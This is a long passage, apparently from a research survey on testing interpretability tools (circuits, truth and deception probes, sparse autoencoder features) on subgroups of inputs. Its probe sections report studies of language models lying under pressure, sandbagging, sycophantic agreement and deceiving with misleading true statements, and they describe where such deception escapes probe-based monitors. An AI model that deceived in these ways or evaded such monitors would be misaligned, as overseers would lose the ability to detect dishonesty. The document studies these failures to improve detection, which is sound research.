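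It isn't clear how far this carries over to real data. In the income dataset, Mhasawade and colleagues found that hiding a person's sex from the classifier slightly reduced the gap, the opposite of the simulation's result. But the weak effect of sample size fits an earlier result. Balagopalan and colleagues found that using equal numbers from each group to fit the decision trees did not help on most of the datasets.

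Researchers have since run these tests on explanations written by language models. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models turn SHAP scores into short accounts of why a person received a decision, such as a loan refusal. They generated each account with the person's sex, age or other protected attribute disclosed, withheld, or swapped for a different value. The accounts were less faithful for some groups even when the language model did not know the person's group. This happened because certain values in the data, which were more common in some groups than in others, prompted plausible but false statements. Using a more faithful language model removed these gaps. Gaps in tone and in how much the accounts explained came mostly from disclosing the attribute.

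Faithfulness in that study means agreement with the SHAP scores, so a perfectly faithful account could still repeat SHAP's mistakes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the quality of language models' justifications varied by demographic group, but it describes its faithfulness measure as a black-box proxy that doesn't directly measure what happens inside the model.

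### Choosing the subgroups

The work on causes suggests that an auditor should list inputs that the model might handle differently, as well as rare inputs. For a language model, the easiest properties to test first are wording, position and length. A script can rephrase a question, move the key fact from the start of a prompt to the end, or add more text, and record the correct subgroup label for each prompt it makes. Language, domain (such as law or medicine) and user group usually need a person or another model to label them. Labelling mistakes shrink the measured gaps between subgroups. If an explanation scores 0.30 on medical prompts and 0.90 on others, and a fifth of the prompts labelled "medical" are about something else, the measured score for medical prompts is 0.42.

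Severity of harm is also a reason to name a subgroup in advance, even when there is no sign that the explanation is worse on that subgroup. A mistake about requests for help with a weapon would do far more harm than a mistake about requests for help with a recipe, so the weapon requests need their own score.

Because subgroups overlap, it helps to change one property at a time. In their experiment, Van den Bulck and colleagues separated a label from the properties that go with it by hiding the label, then swapping it, and checking whether the gap remained.

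The auditor should also test combinations, because a failure can depend on two properties at once. In this made-up test set of 1,000 prompts, an explanation scores 0.95 on everything except long prompts in languages other than English:

| Subgroup | Prompts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 0.935 |
| Long | 200 | 0.875 |
| Not in English | 100 | 0.800 |
| Long and not in English | 20 | 0.200 |

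The explanation meets the pass mark of 0.80 on long prompts and on prompts in other languages, but it is nearly useless on prompts that are both long and in another language.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. Seven properties with two values each give 128 full combinations, or about eight prompts per combination in a test set of 1,000. Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combinations of groups because their samples were too small. Someone studying a language model can often enlarge the sample by writing more prompts, which isn't possible with patients or defendants. A reasonable plan is to test all 21 pairs of properties, then add the few larger combinations where a mistake would do the most harm. Prompts written for a test may still differ from what real users type, so including some real ones helps wherever they exist.

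### Testing circuits on variants of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this kind on circuits. They wrote 32 variants in total of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or domain. The tasks were the John-and-Mary task, entity binding (saying which object is in which box), addition, and continuing a repeated list of names. One John-and-Mary variant has three people, another uses the passive voice, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although not every model could do every task.

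For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit made of 5% of the model's connections, and kept 200 other prompts for testing. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the circuit found on those prompts, by more than the noise floor. The results for the 136 pairs were:

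| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The count also treats small and large failures alike. In the addition task, the two pairs that transferred only one way fell short by about 0.03 at most, which counted as a failure only because the task's noise floor was so low. Wording a problem as "the sum of 20 and 40" or "20 plus 40" made almost no practical difference to those circuits.

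Some failures were much larger. One set of prompts lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what a particular box contains. Rai and colleagues made a variant for each position in the list and found a circuit for each variant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first box did progressively worse on later boxes and collapsed on the last:

| Position of the box in question | Circuit found on first-box questions | Circuit found on questions about that position |
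|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth box, faithfulness is 0.93 with that position's own circuit but 0.27 with the first-box circuit. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the score in the full results is 0.80.) The first-box circuit's eight scores average 0.70. From that average alone, a reader would probably think the circuit was mediocre and couldn't tell that it fails on one position in particular.

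The first-box circuit may lack some parts that the model needs for later boxes. This result doesn't prove that the model answers questions about the last box by a completely different mechanism. The circuit found on questions about the seventh box scored between 0.82 and 1.28 at all eight positions, so one circuit can cover them all fairly well. Rai and colleagues likewise say that a one-way transfer could mean either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap.

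They treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of the seven come from the switch between names and letters in the John-and-Mary task, which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, where the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit found on letters scored 0.60 on names, where the names' own circuit scored 0.73. The published account of the circuit, in which the model drops whichever name occurs twice, gives no reason to expect this. Some of the other pairs are less convincing. One counts only because a shortfall of 5.9 points exceeded a noise floor of 5.3.

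The test also misses overshoots, because it counts only shortfalls as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two. The test counts this as a successful transfer, but an auditor should treat such an overshoot as a failure too.

### When every subgroup scores well

A circuit can also pass on every named subgroup because it combines several mechanisms, as one did in a study by Rai and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. They then found a single circuit on an equal mixture of the two tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as each separate circuit on its own task.

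The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two separate circuits. About 28% of its connections appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

This can happen because the search keeps the connections with the highest average scores. A connection that matters only for addition loses about half of its average score in an even mixture, but the remaining half may still put it in the top 5%. Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with their main method, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task.

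Mixing does not always have this effect. With a cruder way of scoring connections, the circuit from the same mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Scoring each task separately would reveal that failure. The result also depends on each task's share of the mixture. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from a mixture of John-and-Mary prompts and repeated lists did 88% as well on the John-and-Mary prompts as their own circuit only once those prompts made up 30% of the mixture. It did equally well only once they made up 40%. Rai and colleagues changed the shares in steps of 10%, so the experiment does not show what happens to a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in a thousand. They warn that a search over the full dataset may recover such a mechanism only in part.

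An auditor can look for a hidden mixture by finding a separate circuit for each important subgroup and testing it on the others, as in the variant experiments. If the separate circuits fail on each other's prompts but the pooled circuit does well on all of them, the pooled circuit probably combines several mechanisms. This test works only if each separate circuit does well on its own prompts. With the cruder scoring method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, and Rai and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from such circuits.

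The size of the circuit each subgroup needs is another clue. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how models close brackets in computer code. A line such as "print(str(str(454" needs three closing brackets, which the models write as a single token. They made one set of prompts for each number of closing brackets from one to four. To find a circuit for each set, they kept all the feed-forward layers (the parts of the model that process each token separately) and added attention heads, the most important first, until faithfulness reached 0.9.

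GPT-2 small needed one attention head for prompts with one bracket, one for prompts with two, and 1,264 for prompts with three. The last figure exceeds the model's 144 heads because the researchers counted each head separately at each token. By a rough count of the tokens in a prompt, 1,264 is about two thirds of the possible total, so this circuit leaves out too little of the model to explain much. There was no circuit to find for four brackets because the model never got the answer right. An auditor who tested only prompts with one or two brackets could easily conclude that a single head is enough for the whole task.

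A model's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of its circuits. GPT-2 small's circuit grew on the three-bracket prompts, where it gave the right answer only 49% of the time. But Pythia-6.9b got every prompt right for one, two and three brackets, and it needed 6, 5 and 146 heads respectively. CodeLlama-7b needed 31, 23 and 5, then 152 for four brackets. An auditor could not have predicted these sizes from one subgroup.

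### Subgroups that nobody lists

Even a careful list of subgroups will leave some out, especially when they depend on how a prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement, the task of following "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many connections within a group but almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks they tried. They argue that it may be impossible to find a circuit that covers every wording of a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways. They hoped that training a model to use fewer connections would push it towards a single circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that it did.

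Some changes of wording have a smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instruction in prompts that ask a model to rate something. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the original and reworded prompts gave circuits that shared 74.9% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample did. Both studies compared only the circuits' connections, not how well each circuit works on the other's prompts. Still, their results differ, so an auditor who finds that one set of paraphrases is harmless can't assume that others are.

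The tabular studies could test groups defined by sex and race because their datasets had columns for both. Rai and colleagues had to come up with their own variants. For entity binding they used 17, which changed the number of boxes, the labels, the punctuation and the position of the box being asked about. None of the 17 moves an object from one box to another halfway through the prompt, so a circuit could score well on all of them and still fail whenever that happens.

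## Testing a probe subgroup by subgroup

An auditor can test a probe on named subgroups much as they would test a circuit. Each input is easier to score, because the probe outputs one number that the auditor can compare with a label such as "true" or "lie", but it is harder to say what a good score proves.

### What a probe is taken to show

Most of the probes discussed here are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer of the model by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, researchers often say that the model represents truth along that direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that the LLaMA-2 language models have such a "truth direction", using simple statements such as "The city of Denver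 is in Vietnam".

As Yetman explains in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a successful probe shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth on the test data. But the probe may have picked up another property that happens to correlate with truth in that data, and the rest of the model may not use the information at all.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a probe's direction by adding that direction to the activations of false statements. They measured how far this moved the model's output towards "TRUE", on a scale where 1 means the model was as confident as it is for true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions from two training methods scored 0.33 and 0.85, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. The intervention isn't conclusive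 either, since a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, without reference to truth, scored 0.70.

### Pooled AUROC and AUROC within groups

Pooling can make even the correlation with truth look much stronger than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 statements about cities, 90% of them true, and 1,000 about companies, 10% of them true. A probe gives every city statement a score of 0.8 and every company statement 0.2, so it recognises the topic and nothing else. AUROC compares every true statement with every false one:

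| True statement about | False statement about | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a city | a company | 810,000 | the true one |
| a city | a city | 90,000 | tie |
| a company | a company | 90,000 | tie |
| a company | a city | 10,000 | the false one |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (810,000 + 90,000) / 1,000,000, or 0.90. Within each topic, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy either, because a cut-off of 0.5 classifies 90% of the statements correctly.

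Pooling can also make a probe look worse. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of statements about cities and companies, and half the statements on each topic are true. The probe ranks the statements perfectly within each topic but scores every city statement higher than any company statement. The AUROC is then 1.00 within each topic and 0.75 overall. The lower pooled figure reflects a real problem, because any single cut-off would misclassify at least a quarter of the statements. An auditor therefore needs both the AUROC within each subgroup and the error rate in each subgroup at the cut-off that people will use.

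Computing AUROC within a subgroup requires negatives from the same subgroup. If the lies in a test set were told under pressure but the honest replies come from ordinary conversations, a probe can score well by detecting pressure.

### The dispute over negated statements

Negated statements became the standard test of truth probes after Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes failed on them. They trained probes (small neural networks in this case) on the activations of LLaMA 30b, using true and false statements on several topics, and tested them on a topic left out of training. They then tested the same probes on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.50. The accuracies at three of the model's 60 layers were:

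| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Companies, negated | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |

Five of the six results on negated statements are below chance. If only 5% of the test statements were negated, the layer-56 probe for scientific facts would still score 0.80 overall.

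A probe with no information about truth would score about 0.50, so a score of 0.37 suggests that it responds to something that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be how closely the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability as text was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Word association isn't the full explanation, because probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did poorly on most of the truth datasets.

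Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions are involved. Activations along a general direction depend on whether the statement is true. Activations along a polarity-dependent direction separate true from false affirmative statements but separate negated statements the other way round. A simplified version shows how this can reverse a probe. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction then carries *t* and the polarity-dependent one carries *tp*. Among affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so the two are identical, and a probe trained only on those statements will use both:

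score = *at* + *btp*

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two contributions. The score on negated statements is (*a* − *b*)*t*. The probe ranks these statements correctly if *a* is larger than *b*, no better than chance if they are equal, and backwards if *b* is larger.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements should solve the problem, because *tp* is then uncorrelated with *t* and doesn't help the probe. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on the two directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann also added negations to their training data, but only about 550 to roughly 16,000 affirmative statements, and their accuracies rose only to between 0.53 and 0.63. Training minimises average error, so negations that make up 3% of the data have little influence on the probe.

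Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that the failures were mostly due to the model, not the probes. Using eight Llama models, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. In the stronger models, the type of probe made almost no difference.

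Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that passed on all six topics may still be too weak to rely on. They also tested each model at only one layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true statement below nearly every false one. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements well.

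The two-direction account fits this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation in activations related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues conclude is halfway through this transition. Marks and Tegmark had already noticed a similar shift in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for affirmative and negated sentences, while in later layers they separated in the same direction.

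Bao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so the failures on two topics might have disappeared a few layers later. But the choice of layer can't explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann originally found, because they used the last few layers of their model. Their result probably had more to do with the model, the statements or the probes. An auditor should treat a result on negation as a fact about one probe at one layer of one model. An excellent score on affirmative statements doesn't help in choosing the layer, since layers 4 and 16 may score equally well.

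### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Negation changes a sentence's form, but subgroups can also differ in what makes a statement true or a reply dishonest. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
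- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where "true" means that most people would consider the behaviour right

Probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the other four, but they did not work on two kinds of lie, where the AUROC was about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question and agreed with a user who claimed to be an expert. Ying and colleagues paired each of these lies with a case where the model kept its answer. The question and the user's biography were the same in both, so a probe could not score well just by recognising the setting.

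The other test used what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. They put an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person in front of true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user then expects falsehoods. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance. Part of that reversal comes from the labels, since the same method with labels that followed the facts would have produced the opposite direction and an AUROC of about 0.72. The failure of ordinary probes on this test depends less on the labels, because reversing them would change the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45, which is still close to chance.

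A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did about as well on each as the best probe for that kind. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. However, when Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such a general direction, its answers got slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased its confidence in the right answers. The model may contain a general truth direction that it doesn't use to produce its answers.

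They also looked for a way to predict which probes would transfer. The angle between two probes' directions accounted for only 56% of the variation in AUROC. An adjusted measure, which gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary a lot, accounted for 98%. It is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. But one of the two probes has to come from the test subgroup, so an auditor who can compute the measure already has labelled examples on which to test the other probe directly.

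Retraining a model can also cause a probe to fail on a subgroup. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the version trained to act as an assistant. A subgroup test on the base model may therefore overestimate how well a probe works on the model people use.

A low score on a subgroup may also mean that there is little for any linear probe to find. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information that the first probe missed, though even the second probe was far from perfect. An auditor can make this comparison by training a separate probe on each subgroup. Without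 it, a score of 0.57 could mean either that the probe is poor or that the model never computed the answer.

### Ten deception datasets and one default probe

Deception probes are meant to detect an intention to mislead, and their results vary even more between subgroups. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from an existing method that uses pairs of instructions. They presented a plain fact, such as one about the blue whale, as the reply of the language model Gemma 2 9B, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe could not rely on whether the stated fact turned out to be true.

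They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, facts and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. They therefore wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forged evidence. They also wrote 34 other pairs that expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words.

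The test data came from ten datasets of the model's own replies. Some asked it to lie on behalf of an employer, some to mislead a user in a game, and some to do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities (sandbagging). The default probe's mean AUROC over the ten was 0.689, with a range from 0.374 to 0.984. These are five of them, with the score of whichever of the 16 specialised probes did best on each:

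| Dataset | Default probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about well-known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The mean of 0.689 describes none of these five well. On lies under pressure, the default probe scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies over half the time. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answered a question about known software faults. The default probe flagged this answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a model breaking with its role, which here meant telling the truth. The expectation-inverted statements similarly separate truth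 from expectation.

To find a better universal probe, they then chose the one that did best on 50 replies from each of three datasets. Its mean AUROC over all ten datasets was 0.721, a gain of 0.032. When they instead used the best specialised probe for each dataset, the mean was 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because each specialised probe was chosen by its score on the same replies used to measure it. Nobody deploying a probe would have those labels. Chance also inflates the score of whichever probe is chosen. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.04, which is about right for 200 replies. The best of the 16 would then score about 0.77 on average. The actual inflation is probably smaller, because the real probes' errors are correlated: all the probes are scored on the same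 replies, and many detect much the same thing.

Natarajan and colleagues tested how well the choices held up on new data. They picked the best specialised probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But on the dataset about repeating a lie, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20. These rankings don't show how much of the 0.108 would remain on new data.

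In another test, they generated replies for each of the 16 types of deception and tried the probe designed for that type. It beat the default probe for 12 types and was among the top three probes for eight. They take this as a sign that the ceiling is reachable when the type of deception is known in advance. That seems optimistic, because the probe designed for a type was often not the best one for it. The model was also following explicit instructions to deceive, which resembles the probes' training more than spontaneous deception would.

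The comparison between 0.032 and 0.108 is also biased towards specialised probes, because the universal probe had to be chosen on three datasets, including the game on which the default probe already scored 0.984. A universal probe chosen on examples from all ten datasets might have gained more. Probes trained on part of a dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. This is the strongest evidence that better probes are possible, although these probes may have relied partly on quirks of each dataset.

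### Subgroups that a probe handles well

Some changes to the inputs that look important do little harm. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions and their answers in the register, or style, of a textbook, a patient, a doctor's notes and informal internet English. This changed the style but not the medical content. They tested four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

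| Change from the training data | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different register | 0.10 |
| Different exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Different exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

AUROC was at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones in all 16 combinations of model and register, possibly because rare diseases have distinctive vocabulary. As with the metal implants in the X-ray data, rarity alone did not make a subgroup difficult.

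The mean AUROC on textbook questions was 0.775, or 0.275 above chance, so the drop of 0.095 removes about a third of the probes' advantage over guessing. That isn't negligible, but it is modest given how different the texts look, and Mishra and colleagues call the probes largely robust to register. These results use the best layer for each register, chosen on the test data. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the mean drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16.

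AUROC also doesn't show how much the best cut-off for separating right from wrong answers varies with the register. In one of the models, that cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. A hospital that set its cut-off on textbook questions could get very poor results on doctors' notes even if the probe ranked the answers in the notes fairly well.

The large drop on MedMCQA could have come from its question format, so Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the original format. The AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, they suspect the drop came from the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. The probes also had trouble with negation again, often rejecting correct answers that contained one.

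### Two repairs and what they need to know

Training a probe on more kinds of data can repair it. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities improved a probe mainly on negated statements about Spanish words, so the benefit can extend to new topics with the same sentence form. The success of Ying and colleagues' combined probe also supports this approach. In the medical study, training on all four registers recovered an average of 0.061 AUROC in the three non-textbook registers and lowered it on textbook questions by at most 0.03.

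Other results look less encouraging. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to detect whether a model's answers were correct on seven sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics. When they trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, performance fell substantially whichever set they left out. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The mixture was never the best training set, though they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

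These findings are compatible, because Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe on kinds of input that were also in its training data. Azizian and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than separate probes. Training on a mixture seems to work well for the kinds it includes and much less reliably for others. Whoever builds the probe therefore needs to know the kinds in advance and include enough labelled examples of each to influence training.

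The other repair is to use a separate probe for each kind of deception. This also requires a list of kinds and a way to build a probe for each, though the instruction-pair method needs only a description of the deception, not recorded examples. Someone must then decide which probe to use on each new input. That is easy if a system has one specific purpose, such as detecting sandbagging in tests of dangerous abilities, but even the best specialised probe for sandbagging reached an AUROC of only 0.657. For more general use, Moustafa and colleagues propose a component that sends each input to the right probe. This component is another classifier, and it may send a rare subgroup to the wrong probe. Running every probe and raising an alarm if any responds avoids the choice but produces more false alarms.

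Using the wrong probe can be worse than using none. On replies in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, Moustafa and colleagues' ordinary linear probes had AUROCs of 0.13 and 0.14, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. A probe built on Bürger and colleagues' two directions scored about the same, 0.14 and 0.15, so a fix designed for negation did not work on this kind of lie. Reversing the scores would fix the ranking here, but only someone with labelled examples would know to do that.

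Neither repair covers a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. An auditor can estimate the risk of missing one by leaving out each known kind in turn, training the probe on the rest, and testing it on the kind left out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does a test of this type, with probes for four language models and up to three kinds of lie that were not in the probes' training data. Only one model has data for all three kinds, so each model's average would partly reflect which kinds it was tested on. A table with a row for each model and a column for each kind of lie, with missing results left blank, avoids this problem.

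Even this estimate may be too optimistic if all the known lies came from prompts. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. But on 13 models that had learned to lie through training, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Labels can also leave out a form of deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which a probe could miss even if it tracked truth perfectly on every subgroup.

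## Testing whether a feature fires on every input its description covers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features, and someone has to work out what each one means after training, whereas a probe is trained to detect something chosen in advance. The description given to an SAE feature implies both that the feature fires (activates) only on inputs that fit the description and that it fires on all of them. The usual methods mostly test the first claim.

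### How a feature gets its description

In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use a typical procedure to score how interpretable a feature is. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect passages on which the feature fires, favouring those where it fires most strongly. They mark the tokens where it fires and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A language model then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages, four on which the feature fires and ten chosen at random, and predicts which ones make it fire. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

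Suppose a feature fires only on requests for help with weapons, but its description is "harmful requests". The four activating passages fit the description, and the ten random ones are almost certainly ordinary web text, so the model will probably classify all 14 correctly. The score can reveal the problem only if a random passage contains another kind of harmful request. If one passage in 1,000 does, this will happen in about 1% of tests.

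*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem, using the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the dataset only after "Hello", the description will probably leave out "Hello" and still get a perfect score. The researchers checked some of their descriptions against exact text patterns. About half were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

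Harder test passages help find inputs that a description covers but the feature misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 passages where the feature fires, 50 random passages where it doesn't, and up to 50 more where it doesn't fire but a feature with a similar direction does. The last group is more likely to contain near misses, such as "Tom" without "Hello", but only those that a similar feature fires on. If no feature in the dictionary fires on requests for help with fraud, this method won't find the fraud requests that the "harmful requests" feature misses.

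As with faithfulness, different scores can give conflicting results for the same description. *DECODE* (2026) points out that nobody has a correct description of an SAE feature to compare it with.

### How a general feature gets holes

A feature can also miss inputs because of the way SAEs are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for reproducing the model's activations accurately and penalises it for using many active features. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Absorption then works as follows:

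1. When the model reads "short", its activations contain one direction for the first letter and another for the word. Ideally, both features fire and each supplies one direction.
2. The SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the output of the "short" feature, which then supplies both directions by itself.
3. If the "starts with S" feature still fired at full strength, the SAE would count that direction twice. Training therefore switches the feature off on "short".
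4. The SAE reproduces the activations as well as before with one active feature fewer, so the penalty is lower.

For 100 words that start with S, five of which are "short", the number of active features changes like this:

| Words | Before absorption | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 95 other words | 95 | 95 |
| 5 occurrences of "short" | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 100 |

Partial absorption also lowers the penalty when the penalty depends on how strongly features fire. Let *p*₁₁ be the share of inputs that contain both concepts and *p*₁₀ the share that contain only the general one. If the specific feature takes over a fraction *δ* of the general direction, the average penalty in Chanin and colleagues' proof is proportional to

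*p*₁₁(2 − *δ*) + *p*₁₀

In the example, this falls steadily from 1.05 with no absorption to 1.00 with full absorption. The proof exaggerates the reduction because it lets the "short" feature's output direction grow longer without penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep the direction's length fixed. The total activation on "short" still falls with absorption, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1.

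Chanin and colleagues found a real case in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 appears to be a good detector of words that start with S, but it does not fire on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still represents the first letter of "short", even though feature 6510 does not fire on it.

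### Measuring absorption

Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of tokens that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. A subgroup like this is very hard to name in advance, because the missed words may have nothing in common except that other features encode their first letter instead.

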